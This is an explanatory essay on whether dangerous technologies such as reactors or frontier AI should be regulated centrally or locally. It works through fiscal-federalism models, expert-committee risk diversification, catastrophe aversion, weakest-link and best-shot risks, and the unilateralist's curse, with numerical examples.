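# Central or local control of high-stakes technology when people are risk-averse and have unequal stakes

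## What is being chosen between central and local control?

Central and local control differ in who decides whether, and on what terms, people may use a technology. Under central control, one authority decides for everyone in its jurisdiction, while under local control, several authorities each decide for their own part. Governments have faced this choice over air pollution, pesticides and epidemics, and now face it over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Economists study the general problem as part of fiscal federalism, the study of which powers belong to which level of government, and formal theory usually starts from their models.

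Suppose a country of ten regions is considering a new type of reactor that is expected to provide cheap power but could have a serious accident. Under central control, a national authority licenses or bans the reactor in all ten regions. Under local control, each region decides for itself, so seven might run the reactor while three do not. The choice between central and local control changes how many decisions are made and how many regions each one covers, but not how useful or dangerous the reactor is.

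Central and local control refer to who sets the rules for a technology, regardless of who builds it or enforces the rules. One company may build every reactor in a country while ten regions license them separately, or a hundred companies may build reactors under a single national rule. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, points out that central governments commonly set environmental standards and leave states or provinces to carry them out. He counts a system as meaningfully decentralised only if local authorities decide how strict the standard is. The United States has used both approaches. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 directed the federal Environmental Protection Agency to set maximum concentrations of pollutants for the whole country, but two years later Congress told the states to set their own standards for water. Oates could find no clear reason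 for the difference.

"Local" can mean a state within a federation, a country within the world or a firm within an industry, so the United States government is central relative to California but local relative to a world treaty. The models work in much the same way at each scale, but their assumptions are more believable at some scales than at others. Economists usually assume that a local authority seeks the welfare of its own residents. This is a fair first guess for an elected state government but a much worse one for a firm, which answers to its owners and may endanger people who have no say in its decisions. Countries raise a different problem because no government above them can overrule them or pay them for restraint.

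### The economists' baseline

Public goods are services, such as policing or clean air, that everyone in a place shares. All residents of a jurisdiction get the same level of these services, even if they want different levels. The case for local control begins with this uniformity, because having more jurisdictions allows the level to vary more from place to place. *Fiscal Federalism in the 21st Century*, a survey of the field by Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, has the same starting point.

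Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that if many towns offer different mixes of services and taxes, people will sort themselves among them. People who want a lot of a service can move to a town that provides a lot and charges for it, and people who want little can go elsewhere, so each town ends up with residents who have similar wishes. The argument assumes costless moves, full information and no effects that cross town borders. Later theorists found that even with free movement, mixed towns of the wrong size can persist where residents vote on the level of service. The evidence is mixed. As Agrawal and colleagues report, Rhode and Strumpf reasoned that sorting should make communities less alike over time but found that they had become more alike, while Banzhaf and Walsh found that people did move into areas where toxic industrial pollution had fallen. Sorting lets people escape a dangerous technology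 only if they can afford to move and the danger does not reach their new town.

Oates's decentralisation theorem (1972) concerns a public good whose effects stay within each region and which a local government can provide as cheaply as a central one. If each local government chooses the best level for its own residents, the total benefit is at least as high as when a central government imposes one uniform level, and it is higher when people in different regions want different levels. This is because a uniform level can be best for every region only if they all want the same one. The result does not depend on people moving between regions.

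The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no licence. Suppose region A would gain 10 from using a technology and region B would lose 6, counting only the effects within each region. Under local control, A permits it, B bans it, and the total is 10. A uniform permit gives 10 − 6 = 4 and a uniform ban gives 0, so local control does better than the best uniform rule by 6.

Now suppose use in A also harms people in B, perhaps because polluted water flows downstream. Economists call such an effect of one authority's decision on people outside its jurisdiction a spillover. If the harm to B is 12, region A still permits the technology because its own residents bear none of that harm, and the total under local control drops to −2. A central ban is then better, with a total of 0. If the harm is 7, local control still yields 3, more than either uniform rule. The ban becomes better only when the harm exceeds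 10, because use in A then does more harm than good to the two regions together.

Most regulation is a matter of degree. Simpson (2020), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, sets out a simple version of a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that handles this case. Two regions each buy some quantity *g* of a public good, which could be safety inspections, at a price of 1 per unit. A typical resident who values inspections at *m* gets a benefit of

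*m* × [(1 − *k*) ln *g*(own region) + *k* ln *g*(other region)]

and pays tax for them. The logarithm means that each further inspection adds less than the one before. The number *k* measures the spillover: at 0 residents care only about inspections at home, and at ½ they care equally about inspections in both regions. A local government buys *m*(1 − *k*), because it ignores the benefit to its neighbour. A central government that must treat both regions alike buys the average of the two valuations in each. The ideal for a region is its own *m* times (1 − *k*) plus the neighbour's *m* times *k*. With valuations of 6 in region A and 2 in region B, the formulas give these results:

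| Spillover *k* | Local levels (A, B) | Uniform levels (A, B) | Ideal levels (A, B) | Net benefit, local | Net benefit, uniform | Net benefit, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 4.14 | 3.09 | 4.14 |
| 0.2 | 4.8, 1.6 | 4, 4 | 5.2, 2.8 | 3.07 | 3.09 | 3.46 |
| 0.5 | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0.39 | 3.09 | 3.09 |

Local control does clearly better than central control when there is no spillover. The two perform almost equally well when the spillover is 0.2. When it is 0.5, local governments buy half as many inspections as they should and lose most of the benefit.

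All of this assumes that a central authority must impose the same level everywhere. A well-informed and benevolent one that could order 5.2 in A and 2.8 in B would match local control when there is no spillover and do better whenever there is one. Besley and Coate thought the assumption hard to defend, dropped it, and attributed the disadvantage of central control to politics instead. In the harsher of their versions, as Simpson presents it, one region's representative is chosen at random to set both levels and considers only that region's interests. With the valuations above and a spillover of 0.2, the levels in A and B are 9.6 and 2.4 if A's representative is chosen, and 0.8 and 3.2 if B's is. Central control then does better than local control only when *k* exceeds about 0.38, compared with about 0.20 under the uniform rule. The theorem's conclusion can therefore hold without its least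 plausible assumption, but for a different reason, and the answer now depends on how the central authority makes decisions.

A spillover does not by itself call for a uniform rule. Oates sorts pollutants by where their damage falls. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so no region controls its own exposure and only a rule covering every region can work. Contaminated local drinking water does mostly local damage, so he would let each locality choose its own rule. More commonly, emissions do some damage at home and some in neighbouring regions, in amounts that depend on winds and rivers. Some central intervention may help in these cases, but the efficient rule will usually be stricter in some places than in others. A central government can also leave the decision to localities and pay part of the cost of protection, with a higher share where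 more of the benefit crosses the border. Neighbours can also bargain. Two states on the same lake can each offer to pollute less, but a downstream state has to offer its upstream neighbour money or something else of value.

How often spillovers outweigh the benefit of local fit is an empirical question, and spillovers are likely to be strong for infectious disease. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control* (2021) used computer simulations of an epidemic to compare policies by a weighted sum of infections and the cost of control measures. In these simulations, decentralised policy generally raised that sum, though in a small range of conditions it did better than a uniform central policy.

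Another objection to local control applies even when no pollution crosses a border. Regions competing for investment may each relax their standards to attract firms until all the standards are too lax, which economists call a race to the bottom. Oates judged the theory inconclusive, since some models of competition between regions lead to efficient standards and others to lax ones. The American evidence he reviewed gave the idea little support. About 82 local air pollution programmes existed by 1956, well before federal standards, and national emissions of particulates had been falling since the late 1940s. Several states later adopted pesticide rules stricter than the federal ones. When the Reagan administration handed environmental duties back to the states in the 1980s, List and Gerking found no general decline in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control. But voters can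 see and breathe smoke, so this is weaker evidence about a technology whose danger is invisible until an accident. It is also weaker evidence about countries that compete for military advantage.

### Risk aversion and kinds of stakes

In the examples so far, everyone knew what the technology would do. When people do not know, their attitude to risk matters. Consider a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal probability, so its average result is 50. Someone who would rather have 50 for certain is risk-averse. The smallest sure amount that person would accept in place of the gamble is its certainty equivalent. If that amount is 40, the uncertainty makes the gamble worth 10 less to them than its average result.

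A common way to put this into a formula is the mean-variance form:

certainty equivalent = average result − *b* × variance

Here *b* measures how strongly the person dislikes risk, and variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Both results of the gamble lie 50 away from the mean, so the variance is 50² = 2,500. If *b* is 0.004, the penalty for risk is 0.004 × 2,500 = 10, which leaves 50 − 10 = 40. Because variance is a square, the penalty grows faster than the stakes. If the prize doubles to 200, the average doubles to 100 but the penalty rises fourfold to 40, which leaves 60, less than twice the original 40.

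The formula is exact when results follow a bell curve and a person's dislike of risk does not change with wealth. Otherwise it is an approximation, and it can be a bad one when the stakes are very large. With a prize of 1,000, the average is 500 and the penalty is 1,000, so the formula values the gamble at −500, even though nobody can lose anything by taking it. This is a reason for some caution about models of catastrophe that rely on the mean-variance form.

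Stakes are high when people could gain or lose large amounts. If each of ten people could lose 1,000, the stakes are high but equal. Stakes are unequal when the amounts differ between people, for instance if nine stand to gain 10 and one stands to gain 500. They are polarised when people stand either to gain a lot or to lose a lot, for instance if five gain 1,000 and the other five lose 1,000. The average is then zero, so an official who only added up gains and losses would see no reason to prefer either option, even though all ten people would care a great deal about the decision.

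Polarised stakes need not involve any risk. If all ten people know which side they are on, each faces a certain result, so risk aversion is irrelevant. The spread between people becomes a risk for someone who does not know which of the ten they will be. This is the idea behind the veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them. Without that uncertainty, a dispute over polarised stakes is a conflict of interest, and better forecasts of the technology's effects would not end it.

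Oates's theorem cannot settle who should control a dangerous technology, because its basic form assumes that each authority knows the costs and benefits. Under that assumption, the only fault of a uniform rule is that it fits some regions badly. Some of the supporting arguments also assume this knowledge. One worry about local control is that residents who may soon move away will neglect the future. Oates replies that expected damage lowers the price of their houses today, but only if people know the future costs and benefits, which they often do not with a new technology.

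Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci (2010), in *Centralization versus Decentralization as a Risk-Return Trade-Off*, compare the two systems by the errors they produce. A central body pools expertise and errs less often than local bodies, but its errors affect every region, while a local body's errors affect only its own. Suppose, though, that expertise is equal, so that any authority, national or regional, wrongly licenses the reactor one time in ten, and that a wrong licence causes a loss of 100 in each region where it applies. The expected loss over ten regions is then 100 under either system. A single national decision leads to a loss of 1,000 one time in ten and otherwise to none. With ten separate decisions and independent errors, at least one region suffers a loss about two times in three, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Since a resident of any one region faces the same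 one-in-ten chance of losing 100 under either system, whether a risk-averse resident should prefer one depends on how far the regions share their losses and whether a wrong decision in one region affects only that region.

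## When does spreading decisions over many authorities reduce risk?

The ten-region example assumed that every authority errs equally often. Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci drop that assumption because a national body can put all of a country's experts on one committee, while regional bodies have to divide them. They work through the algebra in an early draft of their article, *Multilevel Governance and Risk Diversification* (2007).

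### Nine experts in one committee or in nine regions

The model has *N* identical regions and *N* experts. Every region faces the same yes-or-no decision, such as whether to license a reactor, and the same answer is right for all of them. If every region decides correctly, the total value to the country is *G*. A wrong decision is worth nothing, whether it licenses a dangerous reactor or bans a safe one. Each expert picks the right answer with probability *p*, which is above one half, and the experts err independently. Under central control, all *N* experts vote and the majority's answer applies everywhere. Under local control, each region follows the advice of its own single expert. The risks are independent, meaning that a wrong decision in one region harms only that region.

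The committee's advantage comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published the idea in 1785. Suppose three experts are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of experts, the probability of a right majority is

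*P_N*(*p*) = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* experts out of *N*. This probability rises towards certainty as the committee grows. With nine experts who are each right 60% of the time, it is 73.3%. The theorem works in reverse for experts who do worse than a coin toss: if each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 26.7% of the time.

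Under central control the country gets *G* with probability *P_N*(*p*) and nothing otherwise. Under local control each region separately gets *G*/*N* with probability *p*. The totals for the country are:

| | Expected return | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | *P_N*(*p*) × *G* | *P_N*(*p*) × (1 − *P_N*(*p*)) × *G*² |
| Local control | *p* × *G* | *p* × (1 − *p*) × *G*² / *N* |

The last cell is divided by *N* because of diversification, as nine small, unrelated gambles partly cancel out, like shares in nine unrelated companies. With nine experts and *p* = 0.6, central control has a higher expected return than local control, 0.733*G* against 0.6*G*, but also a much higher variance, 0.196*G*² against 0.027*G*². The whole country gets the decision wrong 26.7% of the time under central control and about one time in 3,800 under local control.

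Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci score each system with the mean-variance form, in which *b* now stands for society's dislike of risk. When central control has the higher variance, it still scores better as long as

*b* × *G* < (*P_N*(*p*) − *p*) / [*P_N*(*p*)(1 − *P_N*(*p*)) − *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*]

For *p* = 0.6 the right-hand side is 0.133/0.169, or about 0.79. The table shows how this limit changes with the quality of the nine experts.

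| One expert is right | Committee of nine is right | Variance, central (× *G*²) | Variance, local (× *G*²) | Central control scores better if *b* × *G* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62.1% | 0.235 | 0.028 | below 0.34 |
| 60% | 73.3% | 0.196 | 0.027 | below 0.79 |
| 70% | 90.1% | 0.089 | 0.023 | below 3.06 |
| 80% | 98.0% | 0.019 | 0.018 | below 127 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.010 | any value |

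Once each expert is right slightly more than 80% of the time, the committee errs so rarely that central control has both the higher return and the lower variance. With only three experts and three regions, the threshold is about 89%.

Larger stakes favour local control in this model because expected return grows in proportion to *G*, while variance, which is lower under local control, grows with *G*². Let *b* be 0.01 and *p* be 0.6. If *G* is 50, central control scores 36.7 − 4.9 = 31.8 and local control scores 30 − 0.7 = 29.3. If *G* is 100, central control scores 53.8 and local control scores 57.3.

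These results make up the draft's Proposition 1, under which central control is always best above a certain level of expertise. Below that level, it is best only if risk aversion or the stakes are low enough. The level falls as the number of experts grows. Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci infer that local control suits new technologies, which even experts understand poorly, and that decisions should move to the centre as knowledge improves. They even suggest reading the precautionary principle (that regulators should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it) as a case for decentralisation when scientific uncertainty is extreme.

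An intermediate option is to divide the nine experts into three regional committees of three. With *p* = 0.6, each committee would be right 64.8% of the time, and their combined outcome would have a variance of 0.076*G*². One national committee scores best when *b* × *G* is below about 0.72, three regional committees score best between about 0.72 and about 0.97, and nine separate experts score best above that.

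The claim that good enough experts make central control best for any degree of risk aversion depends on measuring risk by variance. When each expert is right 90% of the time, every region gets the wrong decision about 9 times in 10,000 under central control and once in a billion under local control. Someone who cared enough about avoiding that outcome would still choose local control. A common alternative to the mean-variance form is the exponential utility function −e^(−*aX*), where *X* is the total result and *a* measures risk aversion. With that function, local control does better once *a* × *G* exceeds about 1.3 if *p* is 0.6, and about 7.8 if *p* is 0.9. High enough stakes therefore still favour local control under exponential utility, even when the experts are good.

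### Whose risk falls?

These variances all describe aggregate risk, the uncertainty about the country's total. Individual risk, the uncertainty one person faces about her own result, behaves differently. A resident who will stay in her region whatever happens gets the right decision 73.3% of the time under central control and 60% of the time under local control. Under local control, correct decisions in the eight other regions don't help her if her own region decides wrongly. The good and bad results are the same for her under both systems, and central control makes the good one more likely, so she should prefer it however risk-averse she is.

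Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci acknowledge that in their model all settled residents prefer central control, even where the score for the whole country favours local control. They explain the difference by mobility and by what people care about. Someone who can move, or who wants whales to survive somewhere and not just off the nearest coast, judges by the score for the whole country. But mobility helps only people who can move after seeing the results, because someone who must pick a region beforehand gets the same 60% wherever she goes.

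Insurance between regions can turn lower aggregate risk into lower individual risk. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 to each region, *b* is 0.01 for a typical resident and *p* is again 0.6. Without insurance, the resident values local control at 60 − 24 = 36 and central control at 73.3 − 19.6 = 53.8. If the nine regions share their gains equally, the variance she faces falls from 2,400 to 267, and she values local control at 57.3, more than central control. The same agreement would be useless under central control, because all nine regions would lose together, with nothing to share.

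Insurance between regions works for financial losses but much less well for deaths or ruined land. Insured regions may also take less care over their decisions. Someone also has to make the lucky regions pay. A national government can do this within a country, but no authority can do it among countries. The strongest case for local control over decisions may therefore depend on a central authority over compensation.

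A region that decided correctly may also be able to rescue the others by sending power or doctors, taking in people who have to leave, or showing its neighbours what works. With nine separate decisions, at least one region is right 99.97% of the time. But if one right decision could protect everyone, the risk would be best-shot rather than independent, and the comparison between central and local control would come out differently.

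### Aversion to everyone losing at once

An official might prefer local control simply because it makes it less likely that everyone suffers a loss at once. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this preference catastrophe aversion. If two policies have the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse official chooses the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out.

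The president and vice-president of the United States do not travel together, so that if one dies in a crash, the other can take over. The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four that has to fly when one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each member has a one-in-four chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. Schelling thought they should take the same plane, since this almost removes the chance that some of them will be left to grieve for the others. So whether it is better to spread a risk depends on what the survivors can do for each other and what they lose when others die.

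Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one policy is certain to kill one of two people, and everyone knows which one, while another gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies have an expected death toll of one. Most people would call the second fairer, but it carries a 25% chance that both die. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that anyone who prefers to balance risks between individuals in this way must accept a wider spread of possible death tolls, and so cannot be averse to catastrophes.

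*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes equality in the risks people run beforehand from equality in what finally happens to them. Under either system, every resident of the nine regions has the same chance of a right decision as every other resident, so central and local control are equally fair beforehand. Afterwards, central control leaves all regions with the same result, while local control with *p* = 0.6 leaves some regions better off than others 99% of the time. Aversion to catastrophe therefore favours local control, and aversion to unequal results favours central control.

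Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives more weight to equality. He argues that when everyone is sure to share the same fate, the population resembles one person taking a gamble, and an official should follow people's own attitude to risk without adding a penalty for disaster. In his view, catastrophe avoidance appeals to people only when they worry that a disaster might prevent later generations from existing, and he would count those generations among the people affected. His criteria can penalise inequality when results differ between people. If a right decision gives a resident a well-being of 1 and a wrong one gives 0, central control is worth 0.733 under these criteria, while local control is worth at most 0.6, and less than that if the official dislikes inequality.

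Surveys give little sign that the public shares an official's fear of simultaneous losses. Of the 19 results Rheinberger and Treich list from studies of decisions about lives, 13 point to a preference for the more catastrophic option, three to catastrophe aversion and three to neither. Jones-Lee and Loomes, for example, asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the opposite. Slovic and colleagues found that more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person than the number that kill 300.

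Some studies do find catastrophe aversion. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between the certain loss of one unidentified person in a group and a small independent risk of death for each member. A majority preferred the certain loss, which ensures that no more than one person dies. But Rheinberger and Treich report that a later study by Keller and Sarin found the opposite, with 42 of 53 people choosing the gamble. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear power, where people focused on how many an accident might kill and paid little attention to its probability. This suggests that catastrophe aversion depends partly on the technology and the dread it causes.

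*Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2026) comes close to testing the central-local comparison with real money. Its 91 participants each had a 5% chance of losing €20 and stated how much they would pay to remove that risk. In one version, each participant faced a separate random draw, as under local control with independent errors. In the other, one draw decided the result for everyone in the session, as under central control. Participants offered less to remove the shared risk, although each person's chance of loss was the same, which suggests that people mind a loss less when others suffer it too.

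The stakes in the experiment were small, and most of the surveys asked about fewer than 1,000 hypothetical deaths, so they provide little evidence about a disaster that would destroy a country's ability to recover. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. That is plausible, because a country can still help the families of 200 victims but may stop functioning if it loses most of its population. Aversion to simultaneous loss seems best justified in such cases, where the fate of the harmed regions depends on the unharmed ones.

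### Shared errors, local knowledge and deliberate hedging

Experts read the same studies and may all trust the same faulty test, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that half the time all nine experts rely on one source and are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. With *p* = 0.6, the committee is then right 66.7% of the time, down from 73.3%, and the variance under local control rises from 0.027*G*² to 0.133*G*². This halves central control's advantage in accuracy and roughly halves local control's advantage in variance, so the limit for *b* × *G* falls only from 0.79 to 0.75.

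Shared errors make more difference when they occur under only one of the two systems. Members of a committee talk to each other and may defer to a confident colleague. Scherer (2026) argues in *Investment Committees* that group dynamics distort the decisions of the committees that manage large investment funds. If members of the national committee influence each other in this way half the time while regional experts judge for themselves, the limit for *b* × *G* drops to 0.34. However, nine legally separate regulators reduce aggregate risk only to the extent that they reach their own conclusions. If eight regions copy the ninth, local control is right 60% of the time with a variance of 0.24*G*², which is worse on both counts than a national committee whose members judge independently.

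Local experts may also know things that a national committee does not. Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci illustrate this with two limits that food regulators set for harmful substances. The limit on how much a person can safely take in each day should be the same everywhere unless people differ in how much risk they accept. The limit on how much may remain in a particular food depends on how much of that food people eat, so it may reasonably vary between regions. In the nine-region example, local knowledge would have to raise each regional expert's accuracy from 60% to more than 73.3% to make up for losing the committee. If it did, even a resident who could not move and had no insurance would prefer local control. A national committee could gain some of this local knowledge by consulting people in each region, but it would then need the freedom to decide differently for each.

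A central authority with that freedom could also diversify by licensing the reactor in some regions and banning it in others. Suppose it follows the committee's advice in seven regions and does the opposite in two. The expected return is 0.630*G* and the variance is 0.060*G*². With *b* × *G* = 1, this mixed policy scores 0.569*G*, compared with 0.538*G* for a single national decision and 0.573*G* for nine local ones. In this model, deliberate hedging by a central authority can therefore score almost as well as local control.

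Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci accept that such hedging may sometimes be feasible, but note that it might meet political opposition, because the government would be giving some citizens the option it believes is probably wrong. In the example, residents of the two regions would have only a 26.7% chance of a right decision. An experiment by Keller and Sarin, which Rheinberger and Treich describe, suggests how strong the opposition might be. Participants took the role of a health officer with too little serum to give 100 islanders a full dose against a fatal disease. The officer could give everyone a low dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give the 50 northerners a full dose, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Both options had ten expected deaths, but 52 of the 53 participants chose the equal doses. A government could draw lots to decide which regions received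 the less promising option, which would give every resident the same 63% chance of a right decision beforehand. Under local control, no official has to assign that option to anyone, because the regions that go against the majority do so on their own experts' advice.

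## What changes when one local mistake can harm everyone?

When a wrong licence harms only the region that issued it, the other eight regions can still help it. Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci also consider the opposite extreme, in which all regions share a single result, good or bad, that depends on how many of them decide correctly. The rest of the model stays the same, and *p* is again the chance that one expert is right.

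### How many regions have to be right

Let *r* be the number of right decisions needed for a good result. Under local control, the probability that at least *r* of *N* regions decide rightly is

*Q*(*p*, *r*) = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = *r* to *N*

A weakest-link risk requires every region to be right, so *r* = *N*. Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a viral epidemic, which can spread everywhere from one region that fails to contain it. A best-shot risk requires only one region to be right, so *r* = 1. An endangered species, for instance, survives if at least one region protects it properly. A majority risk requires more than half of the regions to be right. A rough example is a disease that dies out once most regions vaccinate.

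| Right decisions needed, out of nine | Good result if *p* = 0.6 | Good result if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best-shot) | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 97.5% | over 99.99% |
| 5 (majority) | 73.3% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 23.2% | 94.7% |
| 9 (weakest-link) | 1.0% | 38.7% |

A national committee of the same nine experts is right 73.3% of the time if *p* is 0.6 and 99.9% of the time if *p* is 0.9, whatever the kind of risk. For a weakest-link risk, central control is far better, because even experts who are each right 90% of the time are all right only 38.7% of the time. For a best-shot risk, local control is better, and the difference is largest when the experts are often wrong. For a majority risk, the two systems are equal, because the regions' decisions add up just as committee votes do.

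Dividing the nine experts into three regional committees of three isn't the best arrangement in any of these cases. For a weakest-link risk with *p* = 0.9, three committees produce a good result 91.8% of the time, which is better than nine separate experts but worse than one national committee. For a best-shot risk with *p* = 0.6, they produce a good result 95.6% of the time, less often than nine separate experts do. For a majority risk with *p* = 0.6, they produce a good result 71.6% of the time, slightly less often than either nine separate experts or one national committee.

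Risk aversion no longer affects the choice, because all regions win or lose together under both systems. Everyone should prefer the system that makes the good result more likely. Mobility and insurance between regions make no difference either. The mean-variance form can give the wrong answer in this case. With a weakest-link risk and *p* = 0.6, it ranks local control above central control once *b* × *G* exceeds about 3.9, because disaster is 99% likely under local control and the variance is therefore very low.

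The case for central control over weakest-link risks also holds when one expert, rather than a committee, decides for the whole country. If *p* is 0.9, that expert is right 90% of the time, while nine regional experts are all right only 38.7% of the time. The central expert would have to be right less often than that to lose the advantage. For all nine regional experts to be right as often as a national committee, each would have to be right 99.99% of the time.

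Shared errors weakened local control when risks were independent, but they help it when the risk is weakest-link, meaning that one failure can harm everyone. If all nine experts again rely on one source half the time, the chance that all nine are right rises from 38.7% to 64.4%, so variety among local authorities is dangerous in this case. Variety is useful when the risk is best-shot, meaning that one success can save everyone. With *p* = 0.6, the same reliance on one source lowers the chance that at least one region is right from 99.97% to 80.0%.

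The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health encourages members to adopt common international standards. Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci argue that the organization's judges should consider whether a risk is independent, weakest-link or best-shot before pressing countries to harmonise their rules. They report that no panel had done so as of 2007.

### The unilateralist's curse

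Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects it to do more good than harm and goes ahead, cooling the whole world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which a group of well-meaning actors can do harm because each of them can act alone. Whether anyone acts then depends on the most optimistic actor's estimate of the net benefit, which is likely to be too high.

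In their model, each of *N* actors estimates the value of an initiative to everyone and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error. If the initiative is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability *q* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose the initiative's true value is −1 and the errors in the actors' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the initiative beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 49.9% with four actors, 57.8% with five and 96.8% with twenty. The formula is the same as in the weakest-link calculation, with *q* in place of 1 − *p*. No actor in the model is selfish or has a biased estimate, and the average of the twenty estimates would probably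 be close to the truth.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to share evidence and arguments before deciding. This may resolve the disagreement, but the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes they should not spread the information at all.

Actors can also discount their own estimates. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction has often paid too much, at least in the other bidders' opinion. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Similarly, an actor can ask what the initiative is likely to be worth if everyone else has judged it more harshly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of initiatives also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard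 deviation of 1, each of four actors should act only when their own estimate exceeds about 1. For the initiative worth −1, this lowers the chance that someone goes ahead from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also lowers the chance for an initiative worth +1, but only from 99.9% to 93.8%.

A third remedy is to let someone else decide. With five actors, even letting only the tallest act would lower the risk from 57.8% to 15.9%, and a majority vote would lower it to 3.1%. Existing laws can serve the same purpose, but national laws only shift the problem from individual actors to countries, since the country that views the initiative most favourably will permit it. Actors can also create a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar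 conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Holding a vote requires deciding who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which three actors can each undertake an initiative and two favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. It might be better to count those people's votes too. In another case, one of five countries wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, which gives the other four some reason to exclude it. Deferring to a vote works only if everyone capable of acting does so, which is hard to secure without an authority that can enforce the result.

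*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a problem for every group of agents. Actors who know they are fallible can learn from others' restraint. Suppose a reactor is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, each of nine experts is right 60% of the time, and only one thinks it is safe. On her own evidence, that expert should put the chance of safety at 60%. If she learns that the other eight judged it dangerous, she should lower her estimate to 5.5%.

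The objection is sound in principle, and Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about fully rational agents. In practice, learning from others' restraint is harder because silence is ambiguous. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were making the same discovery, and at first he told nobody. Other scientists' silence could have meant that they had decided not to speak or had noticed nothing. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and his decision set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

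The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block an initiative. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution. If five such members estimated the value of a resolution that was really worth +1, with the same errors as before, at least one would wrongly veto it 57.8% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore replaces a bias towards the most optimistic estimate with a bias towards the most pessimistic one.

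Another objection is that conformity might not have improved the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit this. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks’ successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. These replies are plausible, but they also mean that the case for conformity depends on how much other pressure to conform already exists.

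### Any one or all

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz had earlier studied the same choice within organisations. Their paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985) compares two ways of arranging two fallible reviewers. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a project, so a project that one rejects may still be accepted by the other. In a hierarchy, both must approve it. If each reviewer independently approves a given project with probability *a*, the polyarchy accepts it with probability *a*(2 − *a*) and the hierarchy with probability *a*². The polyarchy's probability of accepting the project is therefore higher by 2*a*(1 − *a*), whether the project is good or bad.

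Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The polyarchy accepts 96% of the good and 51% of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 64% of the good and 9% of the bad. Moving from the hierarchy to the polyarchy adds 32 percentage points of good projects and 42 of bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the polyarchy is better only when the gain from a good project is at least 1.31 times the loss from a bad one. The polyarchy would suit small inventions that investors can easily abandon, but not a technology whose possible harm is ten times its possible benefit.

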